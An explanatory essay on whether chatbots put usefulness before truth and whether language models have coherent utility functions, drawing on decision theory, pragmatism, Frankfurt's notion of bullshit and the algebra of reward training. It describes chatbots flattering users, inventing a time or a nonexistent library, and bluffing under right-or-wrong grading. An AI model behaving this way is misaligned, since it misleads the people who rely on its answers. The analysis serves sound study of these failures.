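# Whether AI systems optimise utility rather than track truth, and whether language models have coherent utility functions

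## What it means to optimise utility, track truth and have a utility function

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer people. Researchers and philosophers use the word "utility" in two different questions about chatbots. One is whether chatbots put usefulness or approval before truth. For example, a chatbot might tell a man that his plan for a café is bold and well thought out when the café would lose money on every cup it sold. Its training may have favoured answers that please him over accurate ones.

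The other question is whether a chatbot's choices are consistent enough that a single scale of value could account for all of them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked for only the letter of the preferred option. We learn very little from one answer, but with thousands we can start to check whether they contradict each other.

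Whether an AI system optimises utility rather than tracking truth is a separate question from whether it has a coherent utility function. A chatbot could flatter everybody and still rank outcomes consistently, or it could always get its facts right but choose between outcomes more or less at random.

### Three things called utility

In ordinary English, utility is usefulness. For a chatbot, that means how well an answer serves or pleases the person who receives it. People who worry that chatbots put utility before truth are using the word in this sense. An answer can please someone but serve them badly, as in the café owner's case. Machine-learning researchers sometimes also use the word for *training reward*, the score that training adjusts a model to increase. In economics and decision theory, a *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

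Economists have made mistakes by confusing different senses of "utility". In *Lessons from economics*, Broome describes economists who define a person's utility as the value of a function that represents her preferences, but also use the word for her wellbeing. The standard theory of risky choice assigns utilities so that one unit for certain counts the same as an even chance of two units or none. If "utility" here meant wellbeing, it would seem to follow that an hour of some pleasure for certain is no better for a person than a coin toss between two hours and nothing. The theory doesn't support that conclusion, which Broome says is not very plausible.

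Similarly, the fact that training increases a chatbot's reward does not mean that the chatbot maximises a utility function. That inference treats reward as a kind of utility, but an answer can earn reward without being useful. Suppose a training program checks only the final number in an answer to an algebra problem. An answer with the right number and an incomprehensible derivation earns full reward but teaches almost nothing to a student who wanted to learn algebra.

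Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward does not determine what a trained system prefers. He imagines a person who trains an AI agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, which involved trash and bins but not the button. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect the agent to seize the button. A critic may object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward in training. If the goal is the only red object around, for example, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it.

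It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Turner limits the claim to a family of training methods that includes the usual one for chatbots, but he also says that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one objection is that the claim fails even within that family, because training can produce an inner algorithm that itself learns. Either way, the fact that reward shaped a chatbot does not establish that the chatbot pursues reward, and anyone who thinks it does has to show this by studying the chatbot. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against conflating the models that score answers in training with a language model's own values.

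Whether a system has a utility function is a separate question from whether it is useful. A chatbot that always picks the shorter of two answers chooses consistently, and its utility function can be the negative of the word count, but it would be little help to someone who wanted a full biography of Napoleon. Another chatbot might be excellent with tax forms and yet pick a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday, and a holiday over a parrot. It has no utility function, because no assignment of numbers fits those three choices.

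### How developers make a chatbot, and where truth comes in

Developers start with a huge collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 0.11 for nine tenths. This stage rewards resemblance to the text. Truth affects it only through what people wrote, so training rewards the model for predicting a common falsehood as much as for predicting an equally common truth.

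*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model which fits its training text well will still produce some errors, even if that text is perfectly accurate. These errors are especially likely for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays.

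This first stage produces a *base model*, which treats instructions as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Given a request for a recipe, it may continue with another request for a recipe. So developers next collect demonstrations, which are good answers by people or by stronger models, and train the model to imitate them. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs and their failures, explains that the model is still learning to predict the next token, but now on an expert's text. In one of Verma's runs, the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. This measures how well the model agrees with the demonstrator, not whether the demonstrations were true, which depends on what the demonstrators knew and how careful they were.

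Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works like this:

1. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
3. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

(Direct preference optimization, a variant that takes less compute, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons.) RLHF rewards predicted approval, so truth counts to the extent that the people comparing answers notice falsehoods and mind them. If nobody checks the café's arithmetic, praise may well score higher than a correction. This is why people worry about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Verma thinks this stage shapes taste well but correctness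 poorly, because the judge is itself a model and open to flattery. That warning seems right, but raters do catch some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced how often models repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

For some tasks, developers don't need a judge of taste, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests. In reinforcement learning on these checkable tasks, the model makes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This rewards truth directly, in the form of correctness, but only the correctness that the program tests for. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

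Even an accurate checker can reward bluffing. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, and that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with one chance in ten of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found this right-or-wrong grading in nine of the ten public benchmarks they examined. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. Their proposal concerns tests of finished models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward.

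Developers do not always run these stages once and in order. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, and then repeated both, as Verma recounts. A finished chatbot has therefore been shaped by several different scores, and "the thing it was trained to maximise" may not refer to any single thing.

### Tracking the truth and asserting it

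A system tracks the truth about something when its predictions or assertions change as the facts change. We can test this with the café plan by raising the price of a cup until the business would turn a profit, then checking whether the chatbot's verdict changes. If the chatbot praises both versions alike, its verdict does not track the merits of the plan, even though its praise for the profitable version happens to be accurate.

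The network may still compute the difference. Kalai and colleagues point to findings that a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) carry information about whether the answer is accurate. So we have to distinguish an accurate internal prediction from a truthful assertion, because a network could compute the correct loss per cup and still produce a reply that praises the plan.

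One of their examples shows a related gap. They asked DeepSeek-V3, another model from the same company, for the birthday of the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model's probabilities were spread over many dates, which would accurately reflect its ignorance. But each reply gave one specific date, with no sign of that uncertainty.

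*Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, she is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, she is overconfident. Researchers can measure a chatbot's calibration in the same way, using either the confidence stated in its replies or the probabilities the network assigns to possible answers.

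A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days in her town, she can forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts will not track the weather at all. Similarly, a model that gives each of the 365 days the same probability of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, but any date it outputs will be false 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the falsehood by saying that it does not know, but training on next-token prediction does not particularly encourage that answer.

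Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities and does not by itself reach the user, who sees only a sentence, so a chatbot with well-calibrated probabilities may still sound certain about everything.

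### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff to illustrate the terms needed to explain what it takes to have a utility function. An agent *prefers* Cardiff to Bangkok if it ranks Cardiff as more desirable or choice-worthy. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

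Completeness is more demanding than it may look, because someone can have no view on which of two outcomes is better without judging them exactly equal. For example, they might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

When there are finitely many options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. Transitivity is needed because if the agent preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, Cardiff's utility would have to be larger than itself. Completeness is needed because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so assigning utilities to two options always implies that the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

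So far the numbers carry only the order. For someone who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, 1, 2 and 3 do as well as 1, 2 and 100. To measure *how much* better one option is than another, decision theorists use lotteries. A *lottery* yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose that our traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. The *expected utility* of the lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

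(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 0.75

So Bangkok gets 0.75. (The scale is arbitrary: 1, 4 and 5 would do just as well.)

A lottery with a 90% chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.9, so our traveller should take it over Bangkok. A lottery with an even chance of each has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should choose Bangkok instead. If she turns down the first lottery or takes the second, she is not maximising expected utility under these numbers, though her ranking of the three cities may still be complete and transitive. So it matters which test a study applies. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" when they are complete and transitive, and treat the expected utility property as a separate question. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 which conditions on preferences over lotteries are enough for an expected utility representation.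 The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it will accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss, known as a "money pump".

### Acting as if one had a utility function

All of this is about how a decision maker's choices can be represented. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* gives the orthodox view that rational decision makers act *as if* they maximise expected utility, though they need not do so explicitly or even have the concept.

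Two programs choose between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The first stores the utilities 0, 0.75 and 1 for these cities and, when offered two of them, picks the one with the larger number. The second uses a list of which city to pick from each pair: Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. It neither stores nor computes utilities. Both programs make the same choices, so the same utility function represents both, and someone who sees only the choices cannot tell which program made them.

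The difference matters when a new option is added. The first program needs only a number for Dublin to compare it with everything else, while the list needs three new entries, which may not be consistent. The number of options matters too. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. If choices are consistent on that scale, a compact internal ranking seems a more likely explanation than a separate entry for every pair. But this is an inference to a plausible mechanism, and a compact ranking could take many forms, including one picked up from human writing about which outcomes are good. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it computes.

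Some philosophers doubt that representation tells us much about an agent's attitudes. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorems linking preferences to expected utility cannot serve to characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities. The vocabulary also puts people off when it is applied to language models. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Jessica, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions" and then "pseudo-probability vectors", while the audience objects that every term presupposes a mind. The as-if reading avoids most of these problems, because saying that a utility function represents a model's choices describes a pattern in those choices and leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything.

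### Stated and revealed preference

One can find out what an agent prefers by asking it, which gives a *stated preference*, or by inferring a *revealed preference* from what it chooses. The two can differ in people, many of whom say they would rather have a salad but then order chips.

Stating a preference and making a choice are harder to tell apart in language models, because both are pieces of text. When a model outputs "A" for the parrot, it does not receive one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore classify their method as mainly one of stated preference. Other researchers infer preferences from the options a model chooses, but their studies differ on whether the model must then carry out its choice.

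The method also affects what one can learn about completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are just choices and the agent has to choose, completeness follows automatically. A model that must reply "A" or "B" will give a letter whether or not it ranks the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by asking each question with the options in both orders and pooling the answers, so that a model which always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time and does not appear to prefer either. They then fit a random utility model, a statistical model that allows for noisy choices. However, pooling does not distinguish a model that ranks two outcomes equally from one that does not rank them, since both can produce an even split.

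Stated and revealed preferences can also disagree in the café example. A chatbot may well say it would rather give honest criticism than empty praise, but it could still give empty praise when a user pastes in the café plan.

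## The philosophical claim that chatbots put usefulness before truth

Philosophers have argued for this claim in two ways. Some compare the way neural networks learn with pragmatism, a tradition that treats beliefs as tools and judges them by their practical results. Others argue that chatbots produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense.

### From fitting a target to counting whatever works as right

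Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, take the pragmatist route. Their subject is artificial neural networks in general, including those that classify images or recognise speech. A network's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. The *target function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that training tries to reproduce, such as the mapping from X-rays to diagnoses. The argument goes roughly like this:

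1. Training keeps parameters that help the network match the target function and discards those that don't.
2. A network can match the target without understanding the problem that people use it to solve.
3. So its parameters need not represent anything in the world.
4. The only standard left is whether the parameters do the job, which means that "every solution that works must be 'right'".

Bikić and Mukherjee support the second step with the example of pigeons that experimenters conditioned to "diagnose" breast cancer. The birds have no concept of illness, but their behaviour met the experimenters' standards. The first step fits catastrophic forgetting, a familiar weakness of neural networks in which a network that learns a new task often loses an old one entirely. Adults remember little from before age three, but they keep the skills they learned then and still know their parents. Bikić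 and Mukherjee infer that people have some criterion of relevance that protects certain memories, whereas a network keeps only what serves its current target.

"Useful" here means useful for matching the target, not for pleasing a user. If the target is a set of correct diagnoses, the useful parameters are the ones that make the network accurate. Bikić and Mukherjee themselves remark that people who call something useful often don't say what it is useful for. We can't infer from their argument whether a chatbot will flatter anyone until we know what its target is.

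They also claim that approximating the target function becomes the network's actual goal, and that solving human problems is a side effect. This is hard to reconcile with their own discussion of rules. Someone who is silent in a cemetery may seem to be following a rule of reverence when she is silent only because she has a sore throat. Similarly, a network's behaviour can fit the description "approximates the target" without the network having that as a goal. They later allow that the system may contain no representation of the goal, which seems the safer view.

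### Does selection for fit rule out representing facts?

The third step is that parameters *need not* represent the world. Elsewhere Bikić and Mukherjee make the much stronger claim that the way people construct these networks "excludes the possibility of mirroring the reality" inside them. The pigeons don't support this. They show that a system can succeed without understanding, so a network's success doesn't prove that it represents anything. But successful networks could still represent the world.

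Suppose we train a network to predict cafés' monthly profits from their prices, costs, sales and rent. A network that memorises its training examples will do badly on new cafés. One that calculates the margin on each cup, multiplies it by the number of cups sold and subtracts the rent will do well on both old and new cafés. If training produces the second network, it does so only because that network's predictions fit the data. Yet some of the numbers inside that network rise and fall with a real café's margin, so they represent the margin in an ordinary sense of the word.

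So a system selected for fit can still represent facts, and selection favours this when representing them is the easiest way to achieve fit. Theorists have proved results of this kind for agents that succeed across a wide enough range of tasks. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that a language model's activations carry information about whether its answer is accurate, and these also count against the stronger claim.

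Another of Bikić and Mukherjee's reasons is that networks process electronic signals, not actual symbols. The same reasoning would imply that brains represent nothing, since neurons only pass electrochemical signals, but Bikić and Mukherjee allow that brains may represent things. Perhaps they think that representing the world requires distinguishing it from one's own picture of it, since they say that for a neural network, whatever it measures simply is what is real. But a network could fail to make that distinction and still carry accurate information about a café's margin, which is all it needs to give the owner an accurate answer.

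Bikić and Mukherjee are more persuasive when they warn of "epistemic myopia", the danger that selecting for fit leaves out truths with no present use. Mathematicians studied prime numbers and knots for centuries with no application in view, before primes became the basis of modern cryptography and knot theory helped to explain protein folding. A system that drops everything irrelevant to its present target would have dropped both. The warning seems right for an X-ray classifier. It is less clear for a language model, because its training text includes number theory textbooks and knowing about primes helps it to predict them, though the worry remains for truths that nobody has written down.

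### James, Russell and what it means for a belief to work

*Bertrand Russell and the Ethics of Truth* (2026) describes pragmatism as a response to the perceived limitations of classical metaphysics and absolute idealism that stood out for radically redefining truth. The American philosopher William James held that an idea is true in so far as it works, meaning that it guides us successfully through experience. In one of his examples, a man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks of a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and reaches the house, experience has verified his idea.

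Bertrand Russell thought that this confused truth with usefulness. According to Kaag's *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, Russell took the pragmatists to define truth as whatever is momentarily useful or comforting, whereas he held that truth is correspondence to an objective reality. Russell also complained that a belief's usefulness is often harder to establish than its truth. He thought it was easier, for example, to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of believing so are good on the whole.

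Kaag replies that Russell was attacking a caricature, because James and his fellow pragmatists saw inquiry as a continual negotiation with a world that resists us. James wrote in 1907 that the true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", since a belief that suits today's experience may not suit tomorrow's. The café owner's belief in his plan may comfort him until he opens and starts losing money on every cup, but James would count it as false, just as Russell would.

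*Memory as Metabolism* (2026) applies this idea to the design of an AI system that stores knowledge for its user. The system has no independent way to check whether an entry is true. It tracks whether tasks go better or worse when it uses the entry, so it eventually drops a false entry that keeps leading to failed actions.

The comparison with James then depends on which consequences affect the score. A rater who compares two replies about the café never sees the café's accounts. She can reward a reply only for how it strikes her at the time, which is close to the momentary satisfaction that Russell accused James of calling truth. RLHF therefore resembles Russell's caricature of James more than James's own view. Running a program against tests is closer to James's view, though tests also cover only the consequences that someone thought to check.

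Some false beliefs stay useful even in the long run. Bikić and Mukherjee give the example of setting a clock forward to avoid being late, which works because of a false belief about the time. They offer it as a case where a belief's truth doesn't matter as long as the belief leads to the desired outcome. But if truth were simply usefulness, this belief would be true, and they couldn't call it false. Their example therefore depends on a notion of truth separate from usefulness.

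### Three ways for usefulness to come before truth

The slogan that utility is "prior to" truth can mean that training selects a network's parameters for their usefulness. Researchers can test this by examining what the training score rewards, or by training the same network on a different score and seeing what changes. If "useful" means useful for fitting the target, the claim is true of nearly every neural network, including one that forecasts rain accurately. It becomes a criticism of chatbots only once someone shows that the score favours pleasing answers over accurate ones.

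The slogan can also be a claim about the concept of truth, that usefulness defines it. No experiment on a chatbot could establish this. Philosophers test it against cases where usefulness and truth seem to differ, like the clock. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defends a version, following the philosopher Richard Rorty, in which practical usefulness justifies beliefs and correspondence to reality plays no role. Someone who holds this view can hardly complain that chatbots put usefulness before truth, because she does not think the two are separate. She could still complain that they serve short-term purposes at the expense of more important ones.

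Finally, the slogan can be a claim about behaviour, that chatbots put usefulness first when it conflicts with truth. This is what people usually fear. Testing it requires a question on which the pleasing answer is false, and some evidence that the model can get the right answer. We could give a chatbot the café's figures as an anonymous exercise, then give it the same figures from an owner who says he has put his savings into the plan. If it finds the loss in the exercise but praises the plan to the owner, it has put usefulness before truth. If it misses the loss both times, it may just be bad at arithmetic.

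The claim about behaviour does not follow from the claim about parameters. A network can have parameters that were all set by how well they helped it match correct answers, and nothing about that origin would make it favour pleasing falsehoods. A chatbot can also flatter people without any training for approval, because its training text contains a lot of flattery.

### Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and ChatGPT

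In *On Bullshit*, an essay from 1986 that became a book in 2005, Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* uses politicians to illustrate the difference. A politician who lies wants us to believe something he knows is false, so he has to pay attention to the truth. One who bullshits just wants to come across as knowledgeable, and may have no idea what is true. What he says may be correct, but he would have said it even if it were false.

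Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the concept of bullshit fits ChatGPT. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2024) quotes, they start from the model's basic task, which is to find a likely continuation of a text. They grant that true sentences may well be likelier than false ones if people are right more often than chance. That could make a chatbot fairly accurate, but it would not give it any intention to convey truths. Human bullshitters also mix in some truth because it makes them more convincing.

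Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshitter. The first is merely unconcerned with the truth, and they think ChatGPT clearly qualifies. The second also tries to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and whether ChatGPT does that depends on one's views about mind and meaning. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucinations", the usual word for chatbots' made-up answers. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also calls "hallucinations" misleading and potentially damaging. A hallucination is a failure of perception, whereas a chatbot produces its true and false sentences by the same process.

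The argument is weakest where it infers from chatbots' design that they don't care about truth. If an examiner marks accurately, a student who cares only about her marks will write down what she believes whenever she has a belief. Her answers then depend on what she takes to be true, even though she doesn't value truth. When she doesn't know the answer, she bullshits by writing something plausible. A chatbot's answers might likewise depend on its internal estimate of the facts for some questions but not others. We can't tell which questions those are just from knowing that likelihood or reward shaped the chatbot. The description of the design is also dated, because developers now train many models on tasks where a program checks the answer.

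### The polite liar

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF makes chatbots indifferent to truth. Raters prefer answers that are helpful, comprehensive and polished, he says, and mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so the chatbot learns to sound as if it knows. He says the indifference comes from the reward, in which truth "carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards it. The name "polite liar" is slightly misleading, since a liar in Frankfurt's sense keeps track of the truth, and DeVilling says explicitly that he means indifference.

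As one example, he reports testing a commercial chatbot in October 2024. Asked for the time in Tokyo, it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, it agreed and apologised. In another exchange, a coding assistant explained how to use a Python library that did not exist and added that it was faster than the standard one.

These are good examples of bullshit but weak evidence that RLHF causes it. A base model would probably also give a time, because in ordinary text a question about the time is usually followed by a time. To show that RLHF is the cause, researchers have to compare models before and after it, as some have since done when measuring what they call "machine bullshit".

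The claim that truth carries no gradient also goes too far. DeVilling says that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. This suggests that polish can outweigh accuracy, but a rater who rejects glaring errors still gives accuracy some weight. The drop in common misconceptions after RLHF that Kalai and colleagues mention would also be hard to explain if the reward took no account of truth. DeVilling also cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers. Nobody in that study assessed accuracy separately, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators were rewarding falsehoods.

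These objections don't undermine the more modest worry about inattentive raters, and his proposed remedy would still make sense. For example, a chatbot should state an answer without qualification only when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualification at 60% to 80%, and begin by saying it is uncertain when its confidence is below 60%. Training would have to reward this behaviour.

### Can something that is not an agent be indifferent?

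Some critics think the whole discussion rests on a confusion. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that ChatGPT has no beliefs, intentions or desires, so calling it indifferent to the truth is a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output.

The objection works against the everyday sense of indifference, which is an attitude. But a thermometer painted on a wall with its mercury at 20 degrees has no attitudes, and its reading still doesn't depend on the temperature. We can likewise ask whether a chatbot's answer changes when the facts change, or when its internal estimate of them does. DeVilling takes this approach when he proposes to assess a chatbot's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to it. This approach loses the blame that the word "bullshit" normally carries, since we don't blame a painting, though we might blame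 a person who sold it as a thermometer.

*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) goes further and argues that "mechanical minds" cannot form beliefs about the world. On this view, people judge whether something is true by using evidence about reality and their own preferences and private beliefs. A machine has none of these and can only mimic the judgement. If that is right, a chatbot's answers cannot depend on what it "takes to be true", because it takes nothing to be true. But text written by people who observed the world is also evidence about the world, and a historian writing about Napoleon relies on it too. This evidence is indirect and often poor, which is a reason to expect errors, but that doesn't show that the machine has no relation to reality.

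Another way to escape the charge of bullshit is to deny that chatbots assert anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats their output as make-believe, which they produce without any intention to communicate. A novelist who writes that a café made a fortune is not bullshitting, because she isn't claiming that it did. But users act on a chatbot's answers instead of treating them like a novel. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the outputs have ordinary meanings and we can judge them true or false. In one of its cases, ChatGPT told a writer, Guinzburg, that it would judge her pieces by reading them as an editor or agent would, and that one of them was "stunning". Because these sentences are meaningful, we can object that ChatGPT does not read like an editor and that an honest system would not say it does.

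Agency matters more for an apology than for a factual claim. The chatbot's false statement of the time in Tokyo would be false whoever or whatever produced it, but *beyond bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, argues that a morally serious apology needs a speaker with the linguistic agency to make it and the moral agency for it to matter. When a friend apologises for misleading us, we expect her to take responsibility and be more careful next time. A chatbot can produce the same words and then make up another time in its next conversation, so we learn nothing from its apology about how it will behave.

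Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, explained meaning without starting from the speaker's mind. He located it in the public and continuing use of signs, where each interpretation gives rise to others. Early AI engineers tended to treat meanings as fixed ideas that could be programmed in advance, and their programs performed poorly. Language models learn the meanings of words from how people use them, which is closer to Peirce's account. A Peircean can therefore accept that a chatbot's words mean something without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

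But Peirce also thought that some signs, which he called *indices*, depend on a real connection with their object, as a weathercock's direction depends on the wind. The chatbot's "3:47 PM" was a correct English expression for a time, but it had no such connection to any clock. If its developers had given it access to a clock, its answer would have changed with the time in Tokyo, whether or not it cared what the time was.

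## When optimising for reward preserves truth and when it does not

A chatbot with access to a clock could still learn to give the wrong time if wrong times earned a higher score. Training makes high-scoring text more probable, so its effect on truth depends on the scores that true and false answers receive. We can work out this effect with a little algebra for the scores developers commonly use.

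### Next-word prediction matches the frequencies in text

Suppose that when a text says how long a goldfish's memory lasts, it says "seconds" 70% of the time and "months" 30% of the time. ("Months" is closer to the truth.) If a model gives probability q to "seconds", its average penalty under the logarithmic score is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. The penalty there is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, so both underconfidence and overconfidence increase it. The same holds for any number of continuations. If the text has frequencies p and the model has probabilities q, the average penalty exceeds its minimum by the sum of p ln(p/q) over the continuations. This sum, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two distributions, is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

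So the logarithmic score favours accurately reporting how often people wrote each answer. A model that gives "seconds" 70% predicts the text perfectly but will usually tell people something false about goldfish. More context can help, because "months" is much more likely in a biology journal, and a model that predicts well has to learn which kinds of writers are right about goldfish. The model may then have quite good information about the truth, but it uses this information to imitate each writer, including the ones who are wrong.

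As mentioned earlier, a model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from accurate text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A judge has to say which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They show that

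error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is the probability that the model outputs an error, and V is the number of valid statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the text. Next-word training keeps δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty. V/E, the ratio of valid statements to errors, is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday never appears in the text, no judge can pick it out, so the share misjudged is high and the model must often output false dates.

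A model can avoid this result by departing from the text. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never makes things up. But it imitates human writing poorly, so its δ is large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A loss of calibration after pretraining is not necessarily a loss of truthfulness. It depends on whether the model departed from the text's frequencies by admitting ignorance or by sounding more certain.

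### What reward training does to a true answer

When developers train on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the new model from the original)

where β is the weight on staying close. *Policy* is the usual word for the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises this quantity:

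new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof line by line. The averages below are over the new model's answers:

1. Write the quantity as β × the average of [reward/β − ln(new/original)].
2. Since reward/β is the logarithm of exp(reward/β), this equals β × the average of ln(original × exp(reward/β) / new).
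3. By the formula, original × exp(reward/β) is Z times the optimal probability. So the quantity equals β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the new model from the optimal one).

Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero.

Suppose a model starts by giving the café owner a true answer 70% of the time and a flattering false one 30% of the time. Raters score the false answer 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Optimising for reward multiplies the false answer's weight of 0.3 by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.39, which gives 2.22, and leaves the true answer's weight at 0.7. After rescaling so the two sum to 1, the true answer's probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 2.22), or about 24%. If raters score the true answer 0.5 higher instead, its probability rises to about 95%.

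The weight β strongly affects how likely the true answer is. The flattering answer's advantage of 0.5 lowers the true answer's probability only to 59% when β is 1, but to about one in ten thousand when β is 0.05.

The formula implies that training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same. So a reward that did not depend on truth would leave false answers as common as they were in the original model, unless they had some other feature that raters liked, such as confidence or praise. This is a more precise version of DeVilling's worry that truth "carries no gradient".

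Suppose raters who miss the café's losses score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher than the true one, while those who notice the losses score it 1 point lower. If a share c of raters notice, the flattering answer's average lead is 0.5(1 − c) − c, which is zero when c is one third. Training then favours the true answer if more than a third of raters notice the losses, and the flattering answer if fewer do.

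*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human approval or from a program that checks answers for correctness. So the objection to reward training should be to particular rewards, not to optimisation itself.

The 2022 paper interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising probabilities in light of evidence. The original model supplies the starting probabilities, and exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence. Bayesian inference leads towards the truth only about whatever the evidence is evidence for. In the derivation in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the model updates on the assumption that its output is optimal for the reward. High ratings for the flattering answer are good evidence that people like it, but they are no evidence about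 whether the café will make money.

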